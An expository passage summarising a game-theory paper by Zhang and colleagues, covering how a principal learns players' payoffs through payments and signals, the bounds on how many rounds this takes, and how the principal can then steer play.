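Zhang and colleagues treat learning one player's payoffs as a zero-sum game in which the player tries to maximize the sum of its payoff and payment, and the principal tries to minimize that sum. The principal starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for each action in proportion to how much the player used it, then adjusts all the payments so that they still average 1 and lie between 0 and 2.

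Suppose driver 2 always yields. Driver 1's payoffs, written so that they average zero, are −0.5 from yielding and 0.5 from going. The payments then average close to 1.5 for yielding and 0.5 for going, so each action is worth 1 in total. If either action were worth more, driver 1 would learn to use it and the payment for it would fall. The difference between the payments gives $g = 1$. Like a toll, the payments also fix the scale of $g$.

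With several players, the principal has to learn each player's payoffs against every combination of the others' actions. It signals the others to play a particular combination and pays them 2 for obeying. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 in the paper, so a player would lose at least 1 by disobeying, and a player with little regret can rarely disobey. The player under study receives a special signal, and the principal adjusts its payments as before. Because the regret bound applies separately after each signal, good results in earlier rounds under other signals can't delay that player's response.

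This method recovers all payoffs to within $\varepsilon$, except for terms that depend only on the other players' actions. It covers even situations that would never arise in equilibrium, but the principal has to create them. These include collisions, as with the subsidies considered earlier.

For $n$ players with at most $m$ actions each and $M$ joint actions in total, the proof gives a number of rounds that grows as

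$$\frac{n m^3 M^3 + n^4 m^4 M^2 C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a game the size of the crossing, with $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 512,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. The paper also proves two lower bounds on the number of rounds. One is $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$, because a player who is allowed some regret can behave exactly as if its payoffs were slightly different. With the same numbers, this bound is only 25 rounds, far below 512,000.

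The other limit grows almost in proportion to $nM$, because the principal has to learn roughly that many payoffs and each round may reveal only one joint action. With 20 players and two actions each, this limit is on the order of a million rounds. Zhang and colleagues don't consider games with a compact description, which might be easier because they can have far fewer unknown payoffs.

The total payment also grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is unavoidable in some games. Suppose one player normally takes an action that makes everyone else's choices irrelevant. The principal learns nothing about the others' payoffs unless it pays that player to do something else, and it has to pay again in every round.

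Once the principal has estimated the payoffs, it can use further signals and payments to steer the players towards outcomes it prefers. Zhang and colleagues prove that its average result, after subtracting payments, approaches the best it could have achieved if it had known the payoffs from the start. The shortfall shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. They leave open whether a principal could steer the players without first learning all their payoffs.
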